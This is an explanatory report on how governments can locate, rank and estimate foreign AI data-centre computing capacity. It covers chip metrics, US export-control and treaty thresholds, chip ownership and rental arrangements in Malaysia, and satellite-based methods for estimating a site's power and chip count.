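# Locating and verifying frontier AI computing capacity abroad

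## What AI computing capacity is and why states want to locate it

AI computing capacity is the rate at which a set of specialised chips can do the arithmetic behind AI models. Developers need it to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using a very large body of data, and then to run the model for users, which is called inference. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, require tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working together in data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that about three-quarters of AI supercomputer performance was in the United States and 15% in China. A smaller but fast-growing share is in other countries such as Malaysia, where a company from one country often owns the machines and a company from another uses them.

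Governments have two reasons to look for AI computing capacity abroad. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and wants to know where the chips go and who uses them. And if states ever agree to limit frontier AI, each will want to check the others' computing capacity.

### Inside an AI data centre

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of the largest AI data centres. Epoch counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or a facility operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. The buildings do not have to share a network, so those listed under one entry may not work as a single machine.

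The basic component of AI computing capacity is the AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many multiplications at once. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Manufacturers build the chips into servers alongside ordinary processors, memory and storage, and operators stack the servers in racks. The chips sit close together because they have to exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* uses a rack from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, as its standard example. The rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre.

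Air cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat. Electricity comes from the grid through a substation, from gas turbines on the site, or from both, with diesel generators as backup.

One chip, or even one rack, is not enough to train a frontier model. By Epoch AI's figures, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4. The H100, an Nvidia GPU that analysts use as a standard for comparison, can do at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a single one would need about 16,000 years. A hundred thousand of them, roughly the number that Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, would need about two months at peak speed, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at its peak. Engineers split the work so that each chip handles part of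 the data or part of the model, and the chips exchange intermediate results throughout the run. Fast switches and cables between the racks therefore matter almost as much as the chips. Inference needs fewer connected chips, because one copy of a model can run on a small group of them and an operator can serve more users by adding copies.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which together have the 16-bit speed of about 7,600 H100s.

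### How to measure it

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measure an amount of computation, such as the total used to train a model. FLOP per second measure the speed of a chip or data centre. People often confuse the two terms, which look alike in print.

Speed also depends on how many binary digits, or bits, each number has. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The US measure, total processing performance (TPP), removes this difference by multiplying speed by bit length. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, gives the definition in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

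TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second, summed over all the processing units on the chip. The 2 follows the industry's habit of counting each such step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. For the H100:

- at 16 bits, 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
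- at 8 bits, 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Where the results differ, the highest one counts. Datasheets often list a figure that assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. The rule excludes sparsity, so using that figure gives a TPP twice the correct value.

In the 2025 text, a data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled class at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the same class if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, reaches 5.92. Without that second test, a buyer could assemble the same capacity from smaller chips. TPP can also be added across chips, so the US licence threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s.

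For whole sites and countries, H100-equivalents are easier to read. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes the peak 8-bit speed of all the chips at a site, without sparsity, and divides it by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the speed of one H100. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, not memory, the network between the chips, or how busy the chips are. Customers worldwide had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

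Electricity is the other common measure, partly because outsiders can estimate it, for instance from satellite images of cooling equipment. A megawatt figure can refer to any of four nested layers that Epoch AI distinguishes: the GPUs, the servers around them, all IT equipment, and the whole facility. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, and the current methodology adds 14% for equipment outside the servers, which brings IT power to about 1.45 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI assumes that cooling and electrical losses raise peak demand by a further 20% at the largest cloud companies and 40% elsewhere, so one H100 can account for about 2 kilowatts of site power.

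Estimating computing capacity from megawatts also requires knowing the chip type. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, an entry on a large site in the Malaysian state of Johor, lists 473 MW of IT power and about 584,000 H100-equivalents as of October 2026. The first two buildings work out at 1.47 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The figure for the later ones is about 0.77, reflecting Epoch AI's belief that the site also holds Nvidia's newer B300 chips. An analyst who knew the power but assumed the wrong chip could misjudge the site's computing capacity by a factor of about two.

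National totals need even more care. Malaysia's investment minister told reporters in November 2026 that the country's 117 data centres had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). That is more than the total facility power of all 96 AI sites in Epoch AI's database (19,600 MW). The Malaysian figure is very unlikely to represent AI capacity in use, because many of the country's data centres serve social media and online shopping, and one industry source told Mustaffa that operators may reserve electricity well ahead of demand.

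### Who owns, runs and uses a site

Even a good estimate of a site's size does not show whose capacity it is. Epoch AI, for example, lists the chip owner at DayOne Nusajaya as unknown. Four roles are involved, and a different company can fill each one.

Another site in Johor shows the split. *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, an article by the Malaysian technology outlet Lowyat.NET, summarises a New York Times investigation that relied largely on unnamed people familiar with the arrangement.

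| Role | What it contributes | Johor site, as the New York Times reported |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Space, electricity, cooling, connectivity | YTL Power, Malaysia |
| Chip owner | Buys the hardware | Megaspeed International, Singapore |
| Operator | Runs the machines and provides access | Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary |
| End customer | Decides what the chips compute | Alibaba, China |

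On this account, Alibaba first committed to becoming Megaspeed's customer. Megaspeed used the commitment to raise money for Nvidia chips, then arranged for a data centre to house them. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and Alibaba and its own customers used them over fibre-optic cables running through Singapore to China.

In Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*, YTL calls reports that it helped move chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and describes its business as co-location, meaning that it rents out space and utilities and sells no computing. The denial and the allegation are partly about different things, because a data centre landlord can truthfully say that no chips went to China even if a company there rents them from its tenant and uses them remotely.

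Financing makes these roles even harder to separate. Corporate records in The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* show that Speedmatrix pledged IT equipment in June 2024 to Apex, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Apex could claim the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations, which gave the reported customer's group a claim on hardware it did not formally own. In November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four related companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* reported that Malaysia would advise data centres not to host them.

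That advice relies on the building owner, who has limited power over the chips. DayOne, for example, is ending Speedmatrix's lease on 18 MW of capacity, according to The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*. A landlord can withdraw the electricity, but the chips' owner still has them and must move them elsewhere.

One company can also fill more than one of these roles. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* relays a Wall Street Journal report on a plan for about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips, with TikTok's parent company ByteDance as the customer. The cloud company Aolani would own and operate the cluster, and it said its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. Nvidia considered the arrangement lawful under the rules before November 2026. The source of the money was less clear. Tom's Hardware's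 *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* noted that Aolani then ran about $100 million of hardware, while the new cluster would cost $2.5 billion.

### Why governments focus on chips

AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could in principle try to restrict any of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives several reasons to start with chips. Frontier training requires large amounts of computing, and the hardware fills big buildings that use a lot of power and are hard to overlook. Chips are physical objects, so a state can withhold them more easily than algorithms, which anyone with a copy can duplicate. Chips can also be counted, and few companies can make them.

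The concentration of the chip supply is especially important. According to the Board, one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Few companies design them, too. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes sales data covering Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. US officials have used this bottleneck. Under the Bureau's 2025 text, chip manufacturers and packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption with, for example, a specification from an approved designer or proof that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Such a rule is workable because it binds only a handful of factories, whereas policing every buyer in the world would be impractical.

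The argument has weak points. Huawei is Chinese, and the more chips China makes for itself, the less useful a count of American exports is for estimating Chinese capacity. Withholding chips also doesn't prevent their use, as the Johor case suggests. The Board itself names renting capacity in another jurisdiction as a way around controls that rely on a chip's location or on tracing shipments.

### Export control and mutual verification

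Export control is one state's decision about its own goods. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the US government says it aims to restrict China's ability to modernise its military, and lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance among the uses that AI chips could advance. Officials with this aim need to know who bought particular chips, where the chips are now, and which country the buyer's ultimate parent company comes from, since the 2023 rule treats a Chinese-owned data centre in a third country much more strictly than a locally owned one. A locally owned operator passed that ownership test even if it had a Chinese customer. Under the US remote-access rule of November 2026, officials also need to know who is using the chips over a network.

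For this task, officials can ignore chips inside the United States and, for the most part, chips made without American technology. Partial knowledge of the rest is still useful, because every diverted shipment they stop is a gain.

Mutual verification would support an agreement in which each state makes commitments about its AI development and wants evidence that the others are keeping theirs. The Scientific Advisory Board lists what the parties might check: the number, location and energy use of chips, whether developers follow agreed protocols, what data they train on, and in which sectors they apply their systems. A Huawei chip in a Chinese data centre would count as much as an Nvidia chip in Texas, and the United States would have to open its own sites to scrutiny. Completeness also matters far more, because a perfect record of the declared sites proves little if a party could hold enough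 undeclared chips elsewhere to train a frontier model.

Verification also has to protect the inspected state's secrets, because that state is a partner and can refuse. The Board warns that even basic facts such as location and capacity may expose strategically sensitive information. Export controls probably make states more reluctant to disclose these facts, since a government that expects its chip inventory to guide further restrictions against it has a strong reason to keep it secret.

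## Deciding which foreign facilities matter

An agency with limited staff has to choose which foreign data centres to examine first. A site can matter to the United States for two reasons. A rival may use it to get computing capacity that US rules deny it at home, or an American company may keep something valuable there, such as a copy of a frontier model, that it could lose to theft, seizure by the host government or a missile strike. Ranking sites by megawatts would not reveal either risk.

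### The tests

Total capacity is the natural place to start because it limits what anyone can do at a site and outsiders can estimate it. DayOne Nusajaya in Johor is the only foreign site among the five largest by IT power in Epoch AI's list.

Chip generation matters because newer chips do more computing per megawatt and China cannot yet make comparable ones. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, relays an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that four Chinese developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, for six leading models. The developers could only have rented or smuggled these chips. US policy also distinguishes between chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case license review for certain chips bound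 for China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

An analyst then needs to know how many of the chips can work on one job, whether on one campus or across distant sites. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites that an operator has networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

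Several companies can share control of the chips, as Megaspeed's arrangement in Johor showed. The US addressed this in the Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme issued in January 2025 but never enforced and now largely rescinded. The rule's programme for pre-approved data centres distinguished the owners and users from the companies that guard the building and secure the software, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* explains.

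In Southeast Asia, the most important test of a facility is probably who can rent its capacity. ChinaTalk estimates that rented capacity abroad makes up about a fifth of China's AI computing capacity, but a third of the part that could train the most advanced models, equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s. It counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as suitable for such training. ChinaTalk calls its model's numbers illustrative, and it infers who some of the tenants are. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the foreign capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. A single customer can also make a site important. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the think-tank researcher Ryan Fedasiuk says, citing the White House, that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand.

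A host government's friendliness and its legal powers are separate considerations, though people tend to merge them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that even close allies may have the legal power to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. The same powers can help an investigator, since a host that cannot inspect a site or question its operator can do little about a suspicious tenant.

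A facility's importance for protecting model weights depends on whether complete weights are stored there, who has administrator access, and who can physically reach the servers. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training. The facility's size hardly matters, because one copy of a model runs on a small group of chips, so a modest inference site may hold the same weights as the campus where the developer trained the model.

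Finally, somebody may attack or seize the site. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Fires and power cuts caused part of the damage, and the water used to put out the fires caused more. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Amazon said in September it had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not moved out of its Bahrain region before the region went offline. Seizure differs from an attack because the hardware may survive. Brookings notes that thieves can carry off H100s much more easily than larger products such as the Cerebras WSE-3, a single chip about the size of a dinner plate.

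A good procedure is to use capacity, chip generation and links to work out what a site could do, then look at control and renting to see who could do it. Weights, host law and physical exposure belong in a separate estimate of what the owner could lose. Adding up a site's scores on all these tests would be a mistake, because good physical security and a friendly host do not make a data centre any less useful to a hostile customer who logs in from abroad.

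### From chips to training runs

A count of chips becomes easier to judge once an analyst has converted it into the largest model those chips could train:

training computation = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a cluster achieves in practice. The calculation below assumes 40% utilisation and a run of 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. At 16 bits, one H100 then performs

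989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

For comparison with the results, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| H100s | FLOP in 90 days | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 758 (the US threshold of 12 million TPP) | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | More than half of DeepSeek-R1 |
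| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | About six times gpt-oss-120B |
| 163,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 |
| 584,000 (DayOne Nusajaya) | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | Between three and four times Grok 4 |

The Nusajaya row assumes that every chip on the site works on one run, which nobody outside the company has shown to be possible.

These figures also depend heavily on the assumed utilisation and arithmetic precision. Scher and colleagues base their cost estimates on 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which would give 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP per H100 over the same period, 2.5 times as much as 40% and 16 bits. Grok 4's total would then need about 65,000 chips. Fewer chips can also reach a given total by running for longer. Even at 40% and 16 bits, 758 H100s could match DeepSeek-R1's total in about five months.

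### The thresholds compared

The US threshold is thus more than 200 times too low to single out sites that could repeat Grok 4's training in 90 days. BIS (2026) says the remote-access rule, which it credits to the Treasury and the National Security Council, is instead meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The limit of 12 million TPP applies only to what a site provides to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations, which includes China, so a much larger site with no such customers stays below it.

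The Diffusion Rule set thresholds for countries, individual recipients and model weights. It aimed to keep large clusters in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse and to have companies store the weights of advanced models securely abroad, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025). Most countries outside a group of close allies would have had a default allocation of 790 million TPP each, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Under an exception for small quantities, a recipient could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) reports that exporters would have needed a licence for closed model weights if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more.

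The European Union regulates AI models regardless of where the chips that trained them are located. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks.

Proposed treaties would ban training runs above thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²², and prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this plan with three others. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthony Aguirre and, separately, Andrea Miotti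 and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁷ and require licences from 10²⁵.

| Threshold | Equivalent in H100s | Intended target |
|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule, 12 million TPP | 758 | Chinese companies' use of controlled chips abroad |
| Diffusion Rule, 790 million TPP per country | 50,000 | Large clusters outside the closest allies |
| Diffusion Rule, 10²⁶ operations | 32,500 for 90 days | Exports of the most advanced closed weights |
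| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 for 90 days | Models that may pose systemic risks |
| Scher and colleagues, 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 for 90 days | Any progress towards superintelligence |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre, 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 for 90 days | Runs well beyond Grok 4 |

The treaty proposals set different limits largely because their supporters disagree about how much existing AI development to stop. A ban at 10²⁴ would rule out another DeepSeek-R1, while a ban at 10²⁷ would allow training with twice the compute used for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale is dangerous and that setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low. That is reasonable if one shares their view of the risk, but their low limit means the treaty would need to cover tens of thousands of small clusters, which are much harder for inspectors to detect.

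### What training thresholds leave out

A developer that only runs finished models uses no training computation, however large its data centre. Yet running models, known as inference, can serve millions of users or support a company's own research. Inference's share of total computation is uncertain. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's view that AI energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference", but also a report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that found the trend unclear. Limits on hardware apply to both training and inference because they don't depend on what the chips are doing. ChinaTalk notes that the US threshold is low enough to cover large inference deployments as well as training.

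Developers can also split a training run across sites. Ten sites of 700 H100s would each fall under the US threshold if their operator could show they were not linked, though together they could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Slow connections between sites used to make this unattractive. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that low-bandwidth training methods make a threshold harder to maintain. A treaty limit on total FLOP would still apply to a divided run, but inspectors would have to find every site involved.

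Efficiency gains are harder to deal with because they make any fixed number obsolete. If, for illustration, the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, and the 90-day cluster would shrink from 3,250 H100s to about 400, well under the US threshold. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limit they propose to become more capable over time, so they would also restrict research on algorithms. A developer can also copy a stronger model, either by training on its outputs, which is called distillation, or by stealing its weights. In either case, the FLOP count of the developer's own training greatly understates the capability it has obtained.

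A training threshold is a reasonable first filter for sites that could produce a new frontier model this year, but falling below it is weak evidence that a site is safe to ignore.

### Should American companies build frontier sites abroad?

Washington has more say over the sites that American companies run themselves, including whether they should be abroad at all. Brookings gives the main reasons companies build abroad. In parts of the United States, a large site may wait years for a grid connection. Some states are considering moratoriums on new data centres, and suppliers are short of equipment and skilled workers. Other governments offer energy, fast permits and subsidies, and inference works better close to its users. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* says that Silicon Valley is exploring moving some computing demand offshore, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE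 are competing for it.

The United States has substantially eased its chip export rules for the UAE. In July 2026 it moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, alongside close US allies, and gave eight American companies licence-free access to chips for their projects there, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026).

However, Brookings identifies four dangers in building abroad: theft or sabotage, foreign legal powers, dependence on the host country and physical attack. Dependence is the least familiar. Once a large share of American AI runs on sites in one country, its government gains leverage in unrelated disputes, and moving the capacity home would be slow and expensive. The United States might even end up promising to defend the sites. Brookings asks which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions, rather than concluding that companies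 should stay at home. The paper is the first of a series, so it does not yet estimate how likely each danger is. It was funded by Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the United States lacks room for more data centres. ChinaTalk puts expected US data centre capacity at 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026. The 5-gigawatt campus planned for the UAE would add about 9% to that, and Brookings itself says that the United States connects new sites to power faster than almost any other country. This suggests that, for now, building abroad is more a way to save time and money than a response to an absolute shortage.

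War has made the savings less certain. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* puts the cost of one gigawatt of AI capacity at $50 billion or more, so the full UAE campus would place at least $250 billion within 200 miles of Iran. As of September 2026, OpenAI, the intended first tenant, had not signed a lease. Builders have kept working on more than $100 billion of Gulf projects without broad stoppages, despite higher insurance costs. The UAE is rethinking the campus and may spread it over several sites, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). One strike would then destroy less, but the operator would have more sites to guard, and the chips would be further apart and so less suitable for a single training run.

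As a compromise on dependence on foreign facilities, the Diffusion Rule would have required American companies with its broadest approval to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country elsewhere. Such a limit still seems sensible, though it doesn't protect model weights, since a thief needs only one badly protected copy. The easiest sites to justify abroad are probably those that run older or openly published models for local users. Frontier training is the hardest to justify abroad, because it gains nothing from being near users and concentrates the most valuable assets in one place.

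### A worked ranking

The three sites below are invented. The capacity figures use the same 40% and 90 days as before.

| Test | Cloud campus | Rental cluster | Inference hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 60,000 | 8,000 |
| Largest 90-day run (FLOP) | 7.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip generation | H100 | Blackwell | Blackwell |
| Links | One network across the campus | One network in one building | None used for training |
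| Control of chips | US cloud company | New firm with unclear owners | US developer |
| Renters | Screened firms, none Chinese | One Chinese AI developer | None |
| Host | Close ally | Neutral, cannot inspect | Partner with broad powers over companies |
| Weights on site | Openly published models | The tenant's own | A complete frontier model |
| Exposure to attack | Low | Low | Within range of hostile drones |

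A US official should look at the Rental cluster first. Its Chinese tenant has about 80 times the capacity that triggers the licence requirement, on chips it cannot lawfully buy for use in China. In 90 days it could do 46 times the computation used for DeepSeek-R1, and in eight months it could match the computation used for Grok 4. The host cannot inspect the building, and because the ownership is unclear, it is not obvious whom to hold responsible.

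The Inference hub ranks next, although it has less than a seventh of the Rental cluster's capacity. It could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time, but a thief who copied the weights stored there would have such a model without training one. An official with good evidence that local staff could reach the servers unsupervised might well rank it first.

The Cloud campus is by far the largest of the three facilities but ranks last. Its customers are known and its models are already public, so a rival would gain little from it, and its location makes an attack unlikely. The ranking would change if the operator rented a quarter of the campus to a company with a Chinese parent, since that quarter has slightly more capacity than the whole Rental cluster. Inspectors enforcing a treaty limit on training would start with the Cloud campus anyway, because it is the only one of the three that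 could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in 90 days.

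## Finding large sites and estimating their capacity

The ranking above took the capacity of each invented site as given. For a real foreign site, an analyst has to estimate capacity from outside, usually without the operator's help. The analyst must find the site, identify its equipment, estimate its power capacity from the cooling equipment and its number of chips from the power capacity, and then work out who owns and uses the chips. An error at any step carries through to the later ones.

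Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, and about a year later the database covered 96 sites in several countries. Epoch publishes its method. The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images to track data centres, but sells its results to companies.

### Finding a site

Searches usually begin with text. Researchers at Epoch AI follow company announcements, news, other databases and social media, then look for the site in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county in Google Earth until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings there to an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. They also came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park.

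Air-quality permits are the next source to try. An American data centre normally needs one because its backup diesel generators pollute the air, and the application lists the number of generators and their power. It may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the facility's owner. Operators often install enough backup to carry the whole site at its peak, so the generators' combined power is a rough measure of the site's total power. The largest AI sites increasingly install much less, so an estimate based on generators alone would be too low for them. Many other countries don't publish these permits online.

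The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, casts doubt on whether someone could find an unknown site from images alone. Large data halls can look too much like other industrial buildings, and automated detection is still mostly an idea. The Mississippi search is consistent with this, since it started from a news report that named the county.

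### Identifying the equipment

An AI data centre differs from a warehouse mainly in what surrounds it. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

| Feature | Appearance from above | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Large building, usually with a flat, pale roof | Building phases |
| Cooling towers | Rectangular blocks with a few large round fans | Cooling capacity |
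| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes with many small fans | Cooling capacity |
| Backup generators | Rows of thin rectangles without fans | Planned backup power |
| Substation | Open grey lot with transformers and steel frames, or a plain building | Power available from the grid |
| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | Power generated on site |

According to the Federation of American Scientists study, most of these features are recognisable at a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel, though recognising the small fans on chillers takes about 30 centimetres or better. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite have ten-metre pixels, enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Sharper recent images cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Cloud can hide a site for long periods.

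A series of images shows how far construction has progressed. The study lists the visible stages in order, from site clearing through foundations, steel frame and roof to cooling equipment and substations. Images taken before the roof goes on can be especially useful because the foundations may show how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

The study covers two sites, Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and gives no global count. At Colossus, the local utility had marked one substation as 150 MW. A newer substation covered about the same area, so the author inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. The utility's later statements agreed with this estimate, although the first substation turned out to be supplying 142 MW.

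Photographs can also show that a company is not following its permits. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had permission for 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

### From cooling units to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the equipment that removes the heat gives an indication of how much electricity the chips can draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the area it covers. The rest is arithmetic:

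IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The 20% and 40% additions mentioned earlier come from peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the facility's maximum power divided by the maximum power of its IT equipment.

Epoch AI tested the first part of this calculation on a building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model predicted 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit gave the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts:

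144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 ≈ 211.7 million watts

The two figures differ by less than 1%. However, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building. If the cooling and IT figures are both right, the building has more than twice the cooling its computers need, perhaps because Google installed spare capacity. An analyst relying only on the cooling towers would then have overestimated the IT power by a similar factor. The permit is good evidence that analysts can estimate cooling capacity from fans, but not that they can estimate IT power from cooling capacity.

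According to Epoch AI, product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be between half and twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. The errors have been smaller in practice. In the two cases where the researchers obtained the real cooling capacity, their estimates were nearly perfect. Where they had some other reference, such as an estimate from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers adjusted it using the reference data after finding larger errors. More generally, they estimate that the model's figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

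Combining several kinds of evidence can reduce the error. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources for total power, including direct reports, cooling and chips. They gave figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For Colossus, where the operator's plans were also public, Epoch AI's estimates ran from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW, according to a study by the Federation of American Scientists. The study treats this as a success, but its author had helped annotate images for Epoch AI's database.

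Misidentifying equipment probably causes the worst mistakes. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. The researchers noticed only because the result was absurd for a building of that size, and a mistake that produced a believable number would be much harder to catch.

### Is the site running?

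A finished hall may still be waiting for chips, power or a customer. Ordinary satellite images give some clues about whether it is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a site in Inner Mongolia, counted buildings as running partly because of coloured smears on their cooling fans. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a smear. The entry also looked for parked cars outside and water vapour above the cooling towers. It did not yet count one building as fully operational because its towers gave off no vapour and a crane still stood over it.

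Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* uses snow to infer which chillers were running at a site in Hebei province. In December 2025, some chillers had snow in their fan openings. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted it, so those chillers were probably idle while others were working.

Thermal imagery offers more direct evidence because it records the heat that roofs, cooling units and substations give off. A series of images could show when a hall started up or whether only part of its cooling was in use. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to decide when a site began operating, but a drone has to fly close to the site, which a foreign government may not allow.

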